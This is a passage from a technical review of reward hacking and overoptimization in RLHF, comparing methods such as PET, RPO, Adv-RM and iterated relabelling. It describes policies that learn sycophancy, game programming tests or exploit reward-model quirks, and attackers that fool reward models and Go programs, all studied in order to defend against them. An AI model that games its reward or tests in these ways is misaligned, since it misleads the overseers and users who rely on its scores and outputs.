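Two answers with the same features get the same score and the same uncertainty, whatever the weights. Suppose one answer recommends the right dose of a drug and another, otherwise identical, recommends ten times as much. If both have the same features, no φ in any region can give them different scores. If similar prose is common in the training data, the estimated uncertainty will also be low for both. AdvPO then cannot steer the policy away from the wrong dose. Reward models from different pretraining runs might at least give the answer with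 the wrong dose different scores.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, provide evidence that the choice of features matters. Their reward model, InfoRM, learns to compress each answer into 128 or 256 numbers that predict human preferences and retain as little other information as possible. They measured each answer's distance from the answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning, using a distance with the same form as AdvPO's u. GPT-4 flagged answers as reward hacking if they were repetitive, overcautious or off-topic. The flagged answers were clear outliers in InfoRM's features, but outliers in a standard reward model's features did not reliably indicate hacking. The comparison with the standard model rests on two-dimensional plots and covers only kinds of hacking that GPT-4 could recognize. Still, it suggests that AdvPO's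 estimate may be unreliable for individual answers even if it tracks the overall gap.

Better features sometimes helped more than a penalty. On helpfulness prompts, a Llama 2 policy trained with InfoRM beat one trained with an uncertainty-weighted ensemble by 48.7% to 15.6%. Also penalizing the distance helped only slightly on these prompts (28.2% to 24.2% against InfoRM alone), but it helped more on harmlessness prompts (39.2% to 16.3%). Compression also risks second-order exploitation, because training discourages features that do not help predict the recorded preferences. A flaw that the comparisons never exposed may therefore disappear from the features.

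### When a supervised loss does the adversary's work

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, let the adversary choose a whole reward model instead of only the final weights. Their objective has no confidence region. The adversary instead pays for any loss of fit to the comparisons:

choose π to maximize min {η · [average r(policy's answers) − average r(baseline answers) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + preference loss of r}

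The minimum is over all reward models r in a class, and η sets how strongly the adversary pushes. Solving this directly would require adversarial training, but Liu and colleagues reduce it to an ordinary loss:

1. Exchange the order, so that the reward model moves first and the policy responds. Under the conditions below, this leads to the same policy.
2. For any r, the best response is π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x), and its KL-penalized score is τ log Z(x).
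3. For a baseline answer y₀, the adversary therefore has to minimize τ log Z(x) − r(x, y₀). By the formula in step 2, this equals −τ log(π_r(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)).
4. Since π_ref is fixed, minimizing this term means making the baseline answer more probable.

The preference loss can also be written in terms of π_r. It then becomes the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. The complete loss is

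DPO loss + ητ · average of −log π(y₀|x)

The second term is the standard supervised loss for imitating the baseline answers. Liu and colleagues use the preferred answers in the dataset as the baseline, and call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

A small example shows the effect of the supervised term. Three answers are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain only one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the second answer has zero probability, so a policy can minimize it and still give the worthless third answer half the time. Adding the supervised term moves all the probability to the first answer.

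The equivalence requires the KL term, which makes the best response unique. It also requires the reward class to be convex in a suitable sense. For example, a class qualifies if it contains the average of any two of its reward models. Networks of a fixed size may not meet that condition. Liu and colleagues also prove a guarantee similar to the one Uehara and Sun proved for environment models. It contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the highest possible reward. This factor is about 22,000 for R = 5, so the bound is very loose.

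The experiments are less persuasive than the derivation. Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared each with a DPO-trained version on 150 prompts. RPO's win rates were 56% and 54%, close enough to 50% that chance could explain them. RPO also scored slightly higher on two public benchmarks. It kept the preferred answers more probable during training, but its loss directly rewards this. In a later test on Reddit summaries with a smaller model, RPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 34.0% of the time, compared with 38.8% for plain DPO's.

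### PET: training the reward model against best-of-n

That test comes from Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, who argue that the KL term in such methods excludes good policies. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), keeps a separate reward model and drops the KL term:

choose r to minimize [average r(best-of-n answers) − average r(reference answers)] + β · preference loss of r

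Here the answer that r scores highest among the n candidates is selected, and β sets how closely r must fit the comparisons. Best-of-n sampling makes the adversarial training much simpler, because this selection already maximizes r over the candidates and no policy needs training at this stage.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Train an ordinary reward model on the comparisons.
2. For each prompt in a batch, draw 64 answers from the supervised fine-tuned model and keep the one with the highest score.
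3. Draw a reference answer from the same model with less randomness.
4. Take a gradient step that lowers the score of the selected answer relative to the reference answer while keeping the preference loss low.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for one pass over the data, then freeze the reward model and train the policy on it with PPO.

In the first section's example of three responses, PET would first select B, whose proxy reward was 4.0, and lower its score. It would then do the same to C, until A had the highest score. PET does not use ensemble disagreement about C to do this. But it can lower C's score only if step 2 draws C and the human comparisons don't support that high score.

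Xu and colleagues used 1-billion-parameter Pythia models for both policy and reward. Their main task was summarizing Reddit posts, and a larger language model judged whether the policy's summary was better than a human-written one. With best-of-64 sampling, the win rate was 39.2% under the PET reward model and 32.0% under the ordinary one. However, the ordinary model's win rate was still rising, from 28.4% at 16 samples to 34.2% at 128, so overoptimization had not yet begun and there was no decline for PET to prevent.

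### Does PET make the KL penalty unnecessary?

Reinforcement learning put much more optimization pressure on the reward models. The table shows win rates against the human summaries after PPO and the KL divergence from the reference policy.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% at 9.2 nats | 7.2% at 192.6 nats |
| PET | 36.0% at 11.6 nats | 40.8% at 114.0 nats |

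Without the KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed but the one trained with PET did not, so PET made the penalty unnecessary in this experiment. By this measure, the PET policy was not clearly better than the usual recipe of an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, which reached 40.2%. The PET policy did better in direct comparisons, winning 57.2% of the time against the usual recipe and about 51% against DPO.

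Xu and colleagues also tested PET on film reviews, where the policy had to continue a review in a positive tone. PET scored 98.3% in the first run, ahead of 95.0% for DPO. But its average over two runs was 96.1%, so it must have scored about 93.9% in the second, slightly below DPO.

Training without a KL penalty is not unusual. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a successful run on reasoning problems that used rule-based rewards and no penalty. That run had no learned reward model to exploit, so PET's result is more surprising. But PET's result does not show that the policy can optimize freely. Xu and colleagues trained small models for one epoch and did not report how the win rate changed during training, so it might still decline with more training. They also did not report whether early stopping would have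 saved the policy trained on the ordinary reward model.

The theory does not cover this result either. Xu and colleagues prove that PET's best-of-n policy does about as well as any other best-of-n policy that the data cover, assuming the true reward belongs to the model class. Best-of-64 sampling is about 3.2 nats from the reference policy, whereas the PPO policy ended up 114 nats away. A typical summary from the PPO policy is around 10⁴⁹ times as probable under that policy as under the reference policy, so 64 draws from the reference policy would almost never include it. PET's pessimism must therefore have generalized to summaries unlike any it had trained on, and nothing ensures that it will do so in other settings.

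Even for best-of-n policies, the proof assumes without justification that the final reward model is the least favourable one for the final policy. Liu and colleagues could justify that step with their KL term and convexity condition, but PET drops the KL term, and Xu and colleagues don't replace the argument. For example, if the reward model ties two answers for first place and the policy always picks one of them, a different reward model might rate that answer lower and still fit the data almost as well.

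### What limits the pessimism

AdvPO limits pessimism with an uncertainty estimator, while PET uses the preference loss. AdvPO's adversary therefore misses whatever the estimator misses. It can't lower the score of an overrated answer whose features look familiar, even if no comparison supports that score. PET's adversary can adjust the features as well as the final weights, so it could learn to separate the right dose from the wrong one. Training encourages this only if best-of-64 sampling selects the wrong dose and the reference answer is different.

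The two methods also differ in when they adapt to the policy. AdvPO updates its worst-case weights as the policy changes throughout training, which adds little computation. PET has to draw 64 answers per prompt during fine-tuning, and its reward model then stays fixed while PPO searches much more widely. An overrated answer that only PPO can reach will therefore keep its high score. Training the reward model on adversarial examples from a policy that searches for the model's errors could extend PET's pessimism to such answers.

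Neither method can correct an error that the comparisons support. If annotators consistently prefer confident answers to accurate ones, AdvPO's region will be narrow in that direction, and PET will incur a higher preference loss if it lowers the scores of confident answers.

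## Finding the reward model's errors with an attacking policy

Developers can train a second policy solely to find answers that the reward model overrates, rather than searching for them by best-of-64 sampling as PET does. They can then add those answers to the reward model's training data as bad examples. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* with a method called Adv-RM. The hard part is deciding which high-scoring answers are really bad. An earlier method asked people, whereas Adv-RM uses a second reward model.

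### Asking people about invented behaviour

The earlier method is ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization", which Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, designed for agents that act in an environment. Such an agent might have to drive a robot into a ditch, an example from Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, before anyone could give feedback on the mistake. ReQueST generates the behaviour in a learned dynamics model instead:

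1. Train a dynamics model on recorded data.
2. Search it for behaviour that maximizes a chosen quantity, such as the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models or the predicted reward.
3. Ask the user to label this behaviour with rewards.
4. Refit the ensemble on the labels and repeat from step 2.

Searching for disagreement and searching for high predicted reward expose different errors. In the first section's example, the ensemble members overrated both B and C, but they disagreed strongly about B and hardly at all about C. A search for disagreement finds B. A search for high predicted reward also finds B first, but it finds C once a label has corrected B's score, and the user can then give C a low label. Searching for high predicted reward also helps the user decide when to stop, because it shows what an agent trained on the current reward model would aim for.

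Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users on a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing video game. The resulting reward models transferred to new starting conditions much better than those from earlier methods, and the labels corrected reward hacking before the agent was deployed. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues later showed in *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* that the method also works in three-dimensional environments with feedback entirely from real people.

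Bukharin and colleagues discuss a similar proposal from 2016 to search for samples on which a reward model and human annotators disagree. Nobody had implemented it for general reward models. Bukharin and colleagues considered the human labelling too expensive, so Adv-RM generates its labels automatically.

### How Adv-RM trains the attacker

Adv-RM uses two reward models, a target R₁ and an auxiliary model R₂, with both sets of scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each prompt x, the threshold T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to the original policy's answers. The attacking policy earns

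R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise

where the constant C is large enough that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The attacker must therefore first satisfy the target model and can then gain by lowering the auxiliary model's score.

Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. Such a large weight matters because two reward models can disagree about a good answer. Suppose R₁ and R₂ score one answer at 4 and 1, and another at 1 and −2. The scores differ by 3 points for both answers, but R₂ rates the first above average and the second far below it. With λ = 10, the attacker's reward is 4 − 10 × 1 = −6 for the first answer and 1 − 10 × (−2) = 21 for the second, so training favours the answer that is more likely to be bad.

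A full run has the following steps:

1. Train the attacker by reinforcement learning, starting from an ordinary language model, and collect the answers it produces along the way.
2. Keep an answer only if R₁ scores it above T(x) and its value of R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the original policy's answers.
3. Pair each remaining answer with an answer from the original policy that scores above average under R₁. Label the original policy's answer as preferred and the attacker's as rejected.
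4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the human preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new reward model in the same way, add the new pairs and retrain again.

No person checks the labels in step 3. If the attacker finds an unusual answer that is really better, Adv-RM will still teach the reward model to reject it. The method therefore depends on a high success rate.

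Bukharin and colleagues first measured that rate with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and two 8-billion-parameter proxies, which differed only in the order of their training data. They counted an attack as a strict success if the target scored the answer above the original policy's average while the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts, choosing the most promising of four answers to each. A policy simply trained on R₁ for three times the best number of steps succeeded 1.3% of the time, because its answers were often good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting.

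Each part of the design contributed to strict success on the training prompts. The rate was 92.9% with the full method, 73.3% without the filter in step 2, 16.4% with equal weights on the two reward models, and zero without the threshold. Without the threshold, the attacker could presumably get a high reward from answers that both models scored low.

The attack also worked on three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human annotators confirmed 100%, 83% and 79% of the attacks respectively, but two language models used as judges gave different rates. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to answers without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all from one model to another, which is why a second reward model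 can expose such errors.

### When disagreement indicates a bad answer

Before retraining any reward models, Bukharin and colleagues checked whether disagreement between R₁ and R₂ is related to answer quality. For ordinary answers from the original policy, its correlation with the gold reward was −0.05. For the attacker's answers, which had much higher disagreement, the correlation was −0.70. The target model's scores were similar in both groups, so they don't explain the difference in correlation.

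Bukharin and colleagues conclude that very high disagreement can identify bad answers, but that subtracting disagreement from the reward throughout policy training adds noise. For example, two ordinary answers with the same predicted reward but uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.5 get different penalized scores, although the difference in uncertainty is almost useless for telling which is better. A threshold avoids this by ignoring small differences, much as MOReL's detector does for environment models.

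This is a reasonable argument against a heavy penalty on ordinary answers, but it doesn't show that a penalty is useless. The penalty's main purpose is to keep the policy away from extreme answers, where the correlation was strong. The size of that correlation needs some caution, because the paper uses the same symbol for plain disagreement and for R₁ − λR₂, and it is unclear which one the correlations describe. If they describe R₁ − λR₂, part of the −0.70 may reflect only that R₂ gives bad answers low scores.

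The test also leaves out the answers that matter most for second-order exploitation, which are bad answers that R₁ and R₂ both rate highly. Training rewards the attacker for making R₁ and R₂ differ, so it doesn't push the attacker toward these answers. Even if error and disagreement correlate strongly among the answers the attacker finds, many others could have a large error and low disagreement.

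### Effects on policy training

To test whether retraining helps, Bukharin and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies on the new reward models. They compared Adv-RM with ordinary training, the mean of an ensemble, and that mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. They also compared it with RRM, which adds comparisons between an answer to the prompt and random answers to other prompts, so it needs no attacker.

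When scored by the gold reward model, Adv-RM's policies matched or beat all the alternatives and showed little overoptimization. Their peak gold reward was only slightly higher than with ordinary training, so the main benefit was that quality held up as training continued. With reward models trained on real human preferences, Adv-RM's policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF. RRM also performed well in this setting, but Adv-RM was more stable.

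The improvement was barely visible on RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model prefers the better of two given answers. The score rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The benchmark contains few answers like those an optimizer finds.

About 1,000 attack examples gave the best final policy, and adding more made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits because the attacker's answers are too alike. For example, a model trained on thousands of unpunctuated bad answers may learn to reward punctuation itself. Two rounds of attack and retraining gave the best results, with minimal gain from further rounds.

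The whole procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF. Ordinary training used 224 hours of A100 processor time, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM added 192 hours to train the attacker that finds errors, six times the 32 hours needed to train the new reward model on them. Two rounds brought the total to 672 hours. This total excludes training the auxiliary model, so a developer who doesn't already have one would need somewhat more computation.

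### When the attack stops working

Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer succeeded. But an attack can fail because the reward model has no serious errors left, because the attacker is too weak to find them, or because R₂ shares them. The success rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Better evidence that the reward model improved is that an ordinary policy, trained on a different objective from the attacker's, could train for longer before problems appeared.

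In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) show how much an attacker's budget matters. They attacked reward models as well as retrievers, which score how relevant a passage is to a search query. One attack made random edits to an irrelevant passage, such as swapping or deleting letters and words, and kept the versions that scored best. The table shows how often this attack succeeded, meaning that the passage ranked first.

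| Retriever | 128 steps, 64 candidates per step | 512 steps, 256 candidates per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Trained against this attack | 9.3% | 78.0% |

After training, most of the passages could still reach the top when the search used sixteen times as many candidates. Training made the attack take more computation, and at the smaller budget it seemed to have removed most of the weakness. A developer who stopped testing there, at 9.3%, would have greatly overestimated its effect.

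Training against one attack also protects unevenly against others. Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model against word swaps chosen using the model's gradients, which cut the success rate of such swaps from 95.3% to 68.3%. The success rate of swaps suggested by a language model, which produce more readable text, fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%, though they needed more edits. Combining several kinds of adversarial training gave broader protection. In RLHF with 8-billion-parameter models, a language model judge preferred policies trained with a reward model that had received this combined training by 46.3% to 42.6% under a weaker KL penalty and by 46.1% to 39.9% under a stronger one. These gains are statistically significant but modest.

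Adv-RM's attacker produces fairly natural text, so its failure to find errors is little evidence of how a reward model handles stranger inputs. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) let an attacker search outside natural language, and a top-ranked reward model scored 97.6% to 100% of the resulting texts above reference answers.

### Repeated attack and defence in Go

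The most thorough test of repeated adversarial training comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that an attacker that amateurs could easily beat won 97% of games against the original version of KataGo, the strongest open-source program. In this "cyclic" attack, the attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones that it wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the ring. A human expert learned to carry out the attack unaided. The attack worked even though Go should be an easy case, since programs play far better than people, the rules limit each move, and a lost game is unambiguous evidence of failure.

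*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions that contained such rings. The original attacker then never beat the program. But after Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further against the defended program, it won 92% of games. This extra training used 8% as much computation as the defence had.

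The second defence resembles Adv-RM more closely. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained an attacker against the current program, then trained the program with 18% of its games against that attacker. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the type of network caused the weakness. The table shows how new attackers did against each defence. "Visits" measure how much the defending program searches before a move, and 64 are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

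| Defence | New attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | A different trick, the "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
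| Vision transformer | Original attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds helped. The program usually beat all the attackers it had trained against, and the separately trained attacker almost always lost when the program searched deeply. But that attacker was trained with less than 5% as much computation as the program, and it won with another version of the same cyclic trick. The different rings look similar to a person, but what the program learned about some of them did not reliably carry over to the rest.

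In rounds five, six and eight, the attackers did rather badly against the programs they had trained to beat. The ninth attacker later beat all of these programs, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training and that the programs were no more robust than the final one. This bears directly on Adv-RM's stopping rule, because a developer who stopped at the first failed attack might have declared the fifth program robust.

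The other obstacle was computation. Defending against a known attack took little, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training the defence. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that faster and more varied attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. More varied attacks would also address the lack of variety that Bukharin and colleagues suspect in their own examples.

A Go program has to withstand anyone who trains a new attacker, while a reward model only has to last through the training of one policy, which developers can stop early or restrain with a KL penalty. Delaying exploitation may therefore be enough for a reward model. However, Adv-RM's failures are harder to interpret than those in Go, because Adv-RM has to infer from R₂ whether an attack succeeded, whereas the Go researchers always knew who had won.

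### Errors that both reward models share

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss bad answers that all its reward models rate highly, such as C in the first section's example. Retraining would lower B's score, but unless C shared features with B, the policy would then choose C, as it did under an uncertainty penalty.

How often this matters depends on how R₂ differs from R₁. In the experiments with a gold model, the two models shared pretraining and preference data, so they should have shared many systematic errors. The attacks on the three leading reward models used an auxiliary model produced by other developers or procedures, so shared errors should be rarer. But the models may still have the same biases if they learned from similar human preferences.

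*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested Adv-RM on two such biases, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and gaming the tests in a programming task instead of solving it. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy did each.

| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
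| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| PPO with an averaged ensemble | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| PPO with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| PPO with a reward model retrained on another attacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% |

Adv-RM prevented about 60% of the increase in sycophancy and 39% of the increase in gaming. That was only slightly better than averaging an ensemble, though Adv-RM's policies were more helpful. Beigi and colleagues blame the remaining failures on biases that both reward models had learned from the same data.

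The last row supports this explanation. Its attacker was trained to earn a high score while evading a detector that examined the reward model's internal features, rather than to find disagreement between reward models. Its answers made better training examples for these two faults. However, the differences are only about four points, and Beigi and colleagues were testing Adv-RM as a competitor to their own method.

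### Protecting the uncertainty estimate itself

Adv-RM corrects the predicted reward but doesn't try to make the disagreement between models more reliable. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) studies whether adversarial training can also protect an uncertainty estimate. It uses 23 image classifiers trained on images altered to cause wrong classifications. None had been trained against attacks on uncertainty.

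Ledda and colleagues measured uncertainty as the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which is zero when the classifier is sure of one class and highest when all classes are equally likely. For each image, they looked for the small changes that lowered the entropy most and those that raised it most. They call the difference between the two resulting entropies the uncertainty span. When the span is small, an attacker can change the estimate only slightly.

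Their theory covers the case of two classes. Let z be the true probability of the first class for a given image. An ordinary classifier with unlimited data learns to predict z. If an attacker can shift any predicted probability by β, the adversarially trained classifier settles at

z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the classifier predicts 0.82 instead of 0.9, and the entropy rises from about 0.33 to 0.47. Adversarial training therefore makes the classifier less confident. An attacker who wants the classifier to look certain about an image starts from a higher entropy and must reduce it by more.

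This explains why such attacks may become harder, but it doesn't bound how low the entropy can fall. Raising uncertainty everywhere also doesn't necessarily improve the estimates. Nearly all the classifiers were underconfident before any attack, and raising uncertainty equally for good and bad inputs wouldn't help tell them apart.

The average span for the 15 classifiers of small photographs ranged from 0.15 to 0.92, and the highest possible entropy is about 2.3. The classifier with the smallest span should not be considered the best, because its design is known to hide the gradients that the attack follows. Ledda and colleagues marked its result as unreliable for this reason. Here too, the attack may have failed because it was weak rather than because the defence was strong. The next smallest span was 0.34.

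A more practical test mixed familiar images with photographs of classes absent from the training data, and measured how well the entropy of six classifiers separated the two groups. Before the attack, their detection scores were between 0.82 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. The attack made small changes to the unfamiliar photographs that lowered their entropy. Five classifiers still scored between 0.64 and 0.68, but the sixth fell from 0.84 to 0.35, which means its entropy now tended to be lower for unfamiliar photographs than for familiar ones. Yet the same classifier was the best of the six at detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar, where its score fell only from 0.94 to 0.91.

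Adversarial training thus gave most of these classifiers partial protection without any special defence for the uncertainty estimate. Ledda and colleagues contrast this with undefended classifiers, whose uncertainty estimates their earlier attacks could completely reverse, but they didn't test undefended versions of the same networks. Entropy also mainly measures ambiguity between known classes, while ensemble disagreement is meant to measure what the models have not learned.

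Applying the idea to a reward model would require an attacker that looks for bad answers on which the reward models agree, which is the opposite of Adv-RM's aim. Neither model's score could identify those answers as bad, so the labels would have to come from outside the models, as they do in ReQueST when users judge the behaviour with the highest predicted reward.

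## Iterated RLHF: relabelling the policy's own samples

In each round of iterated RLHF, people compare the latest policy's answers, and developers use these outside labels to refit the reward model before training the policy again. If the policy has learned to exploit an error in the reward model, its own answers contain the evidence, so developers don't need a separate attacker like Adv-RM's.

### Twenty labels in one direction

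A small example shows how fresh labels correct both the reward and the uncertainty. Suppose the policy has started to write its answers as lists, and the reward model has to learn how many points, w, a list is worth. Before labelling, the estimate of w is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. People then score n lists, and each score equals w plus independent noise of variance 1. (Real labels are usually comparisons, but scores keep the arithmetic simple.) Bayes' rule gives

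new estimate of w = (sum of the scores) / (n + 1)

new variance = 1 / (n + 1)

Twenty labels therefore cut the variance from 1 to 1/21 and the standard deviation u from 1 to 0.22. The table assumes that the flaw lowers the true reward by 1 point, that the noise averages out, and that the uncertainty penalty has a weight of 1.

| Case | True worth | Estimate | Error e | Uncertainty u | e − u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
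| Before labelling | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After 20 unbiased labels | −1 | −0.95 | 0.05 | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| Another flaw, absent from the labelled answers | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After 20 labels, each 1 point too high | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

Unbiased labels remove almost all of the error, and the penalty can safely shrink with it. They don't correct the error on an unrelated flaw that no labelled answer contains, such as invented citations. In this idealized model, the uncertainty about citations stays at 1, so the penalty still cancels that error. The members of a real ensemble might agree about citations without any evidence, and the policy could then switch from lists to invented citations. Another round of labels would correct the error, but only after the policy had started to exploit it.

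Biased labels are more dangerous. If annotators overrate every list by 1 point, the estimate stays at 0 and the error stays at 1, but the uncertainty falls to 0.22. The penalty covered this error before labelling and no longer does, which allows second-order exploitation. More labels make the problem worse, since the uncertainty is only 0.02 after 2,000 labels.

An estimator could allow for a bias shared by all the labels. If that bias also has a prior variance of 1, the variance of w is still 0.51 after 20 labels and can never fall below 0.5. But methods often assume there is no such bias. For example, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, assume the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. They prove that a policy trained with variance estimates is no more likely to do worse than the reference policy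 than one trained without them, but a shared bias would violate the proof's assumptions.

Comparisons carry less information than scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparing two answers that differ by d in some feature adds at most d²/4 to the precision (the inverse of the variance), whereas each score in the example adds 1. Twenty comparisons between a list and a paragraph (d = 1) would reduce the variance from 1 to about 1/6 at best, while twenty between two lists (d = 0) would leave it unchanged. So if the policy writes every answer as a list, comparing its answers with one another can't show whether lists are a mistake. Including answers from earlier or different policies in the comparisons helps.

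### From video games to assistants

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this kind of loop for Atari games and simulated robots. While the agent practised, contractors compared one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and the reward model learned from the growing set of comparisons. In one test, the researchers instead collected all the labels at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and maximizing it could produce bizarre behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, producing extremely long rallies.

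In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues examined what happens when labelling stops. For each of nine games, they froze the reward model from their most successful run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse than agents trained with continuing labels. Its predicted reward rose sharply while its game score collapsed. When labelling continued, they saw temporary drops in performance but no persistent reward hacking.

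Each frozen reward model had been trained on a full schedule of 6,800 labels, spread over the first agent's training. A new agent could still find errors in some of these models. This suggests that the labels had corrected the models mainly in states the first agent visited, leaving them exploitable elsewhere.

Most of those labels came from a program that knew the game's score. With human annotators, results were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Their labels were as fresh as the program's, but they rewarded the wrong behaviour. They favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and this trapped it in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge they also penalized the character's death, which the game's score does not.

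*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, cites a 2020 summarization project and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) as examples of training language models with repeated rounds of RLHF. Bai, Jones and colleagues had found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of training answers in that range. Because a policy trained to score highly would produce such answers, in each round they had crowdworkers compare answers from the best policies so far. They then mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies.

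Bai and colleagues then checked whether the improvement came only from having more data. They trained one policy with about 44,000 comparisons from their early models, and another with a dataset of the same size, split equally between answers from early models, answers selected by best-of-n sampling, and answers from policies trained in earlier rounds. All other settings were the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the source of the answers mattered as well as the amount of data.

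The later comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of choices between early answers, 70% between best-of-n answers and 67% between answers from the later policies. Even after the repeated rounds, crowdworkers' ratings of the policies didn't match the reward models' predictions.

Earlier in the project, many policies had given the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. For harmful requests, the researchers had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two answers, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but gave little guidance on what an excellent reply would look like. More labels of the same kind would not have provided that guidance. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and proposed asking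 for the best answer in future.

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites this project and Meta's Llama 2 as demonstrations that repeated rounds can improve performance significantly. It also notes that outsiders lack full access to the data, models and training details, which makes it hard to tell which parts of the procedure matter.

### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, carried out the first systematic study of overoptimization across rounds, using small open models. Each round had four steps:

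1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset.
2. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the better answer, in place of human annotators.
3. The researchers trained a new reward model, with 70 million or 160 million parameters, on the comparisons.
4. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters against it for 6,000 steps of PPO.

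The study ran four rounds and repeated almost every setting with eight random seeds. The KL penalty's weight was 0.0001, a hundredth of the weight that had prevented overoptimization with the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, so the policies could move very far from their starting point. The study compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
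| Comparisons for the new reward model | The latest round's only; all rounds' together; a sample from all rounds, the size of one round |
| Reward for the policy | The latest reward model; the mean of all rounds' models; the lowest of their scores; one model with averaged weights |
| Starting point for the policy | The supervised model; the previous round's policy; a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights |

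The first-round policy collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, where its gold score turned negative. (The unpenalized policy that collapsed in Xu and colleagues' tests reached a similar divergence.) When each policy started from the supervised model, fourth-round policies kept a positive gold score even at high divergences, whichever comparisons the reward model had trained on. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains were small after about three rounds.

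Training on all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling from all rounds was only slightly better than using the latest round alone, and it made little difference whether the sample could repeat a prompt. All three options require the same 4,000 labels over four rounds, so keeping the old ones only adds computation for training the reward model.

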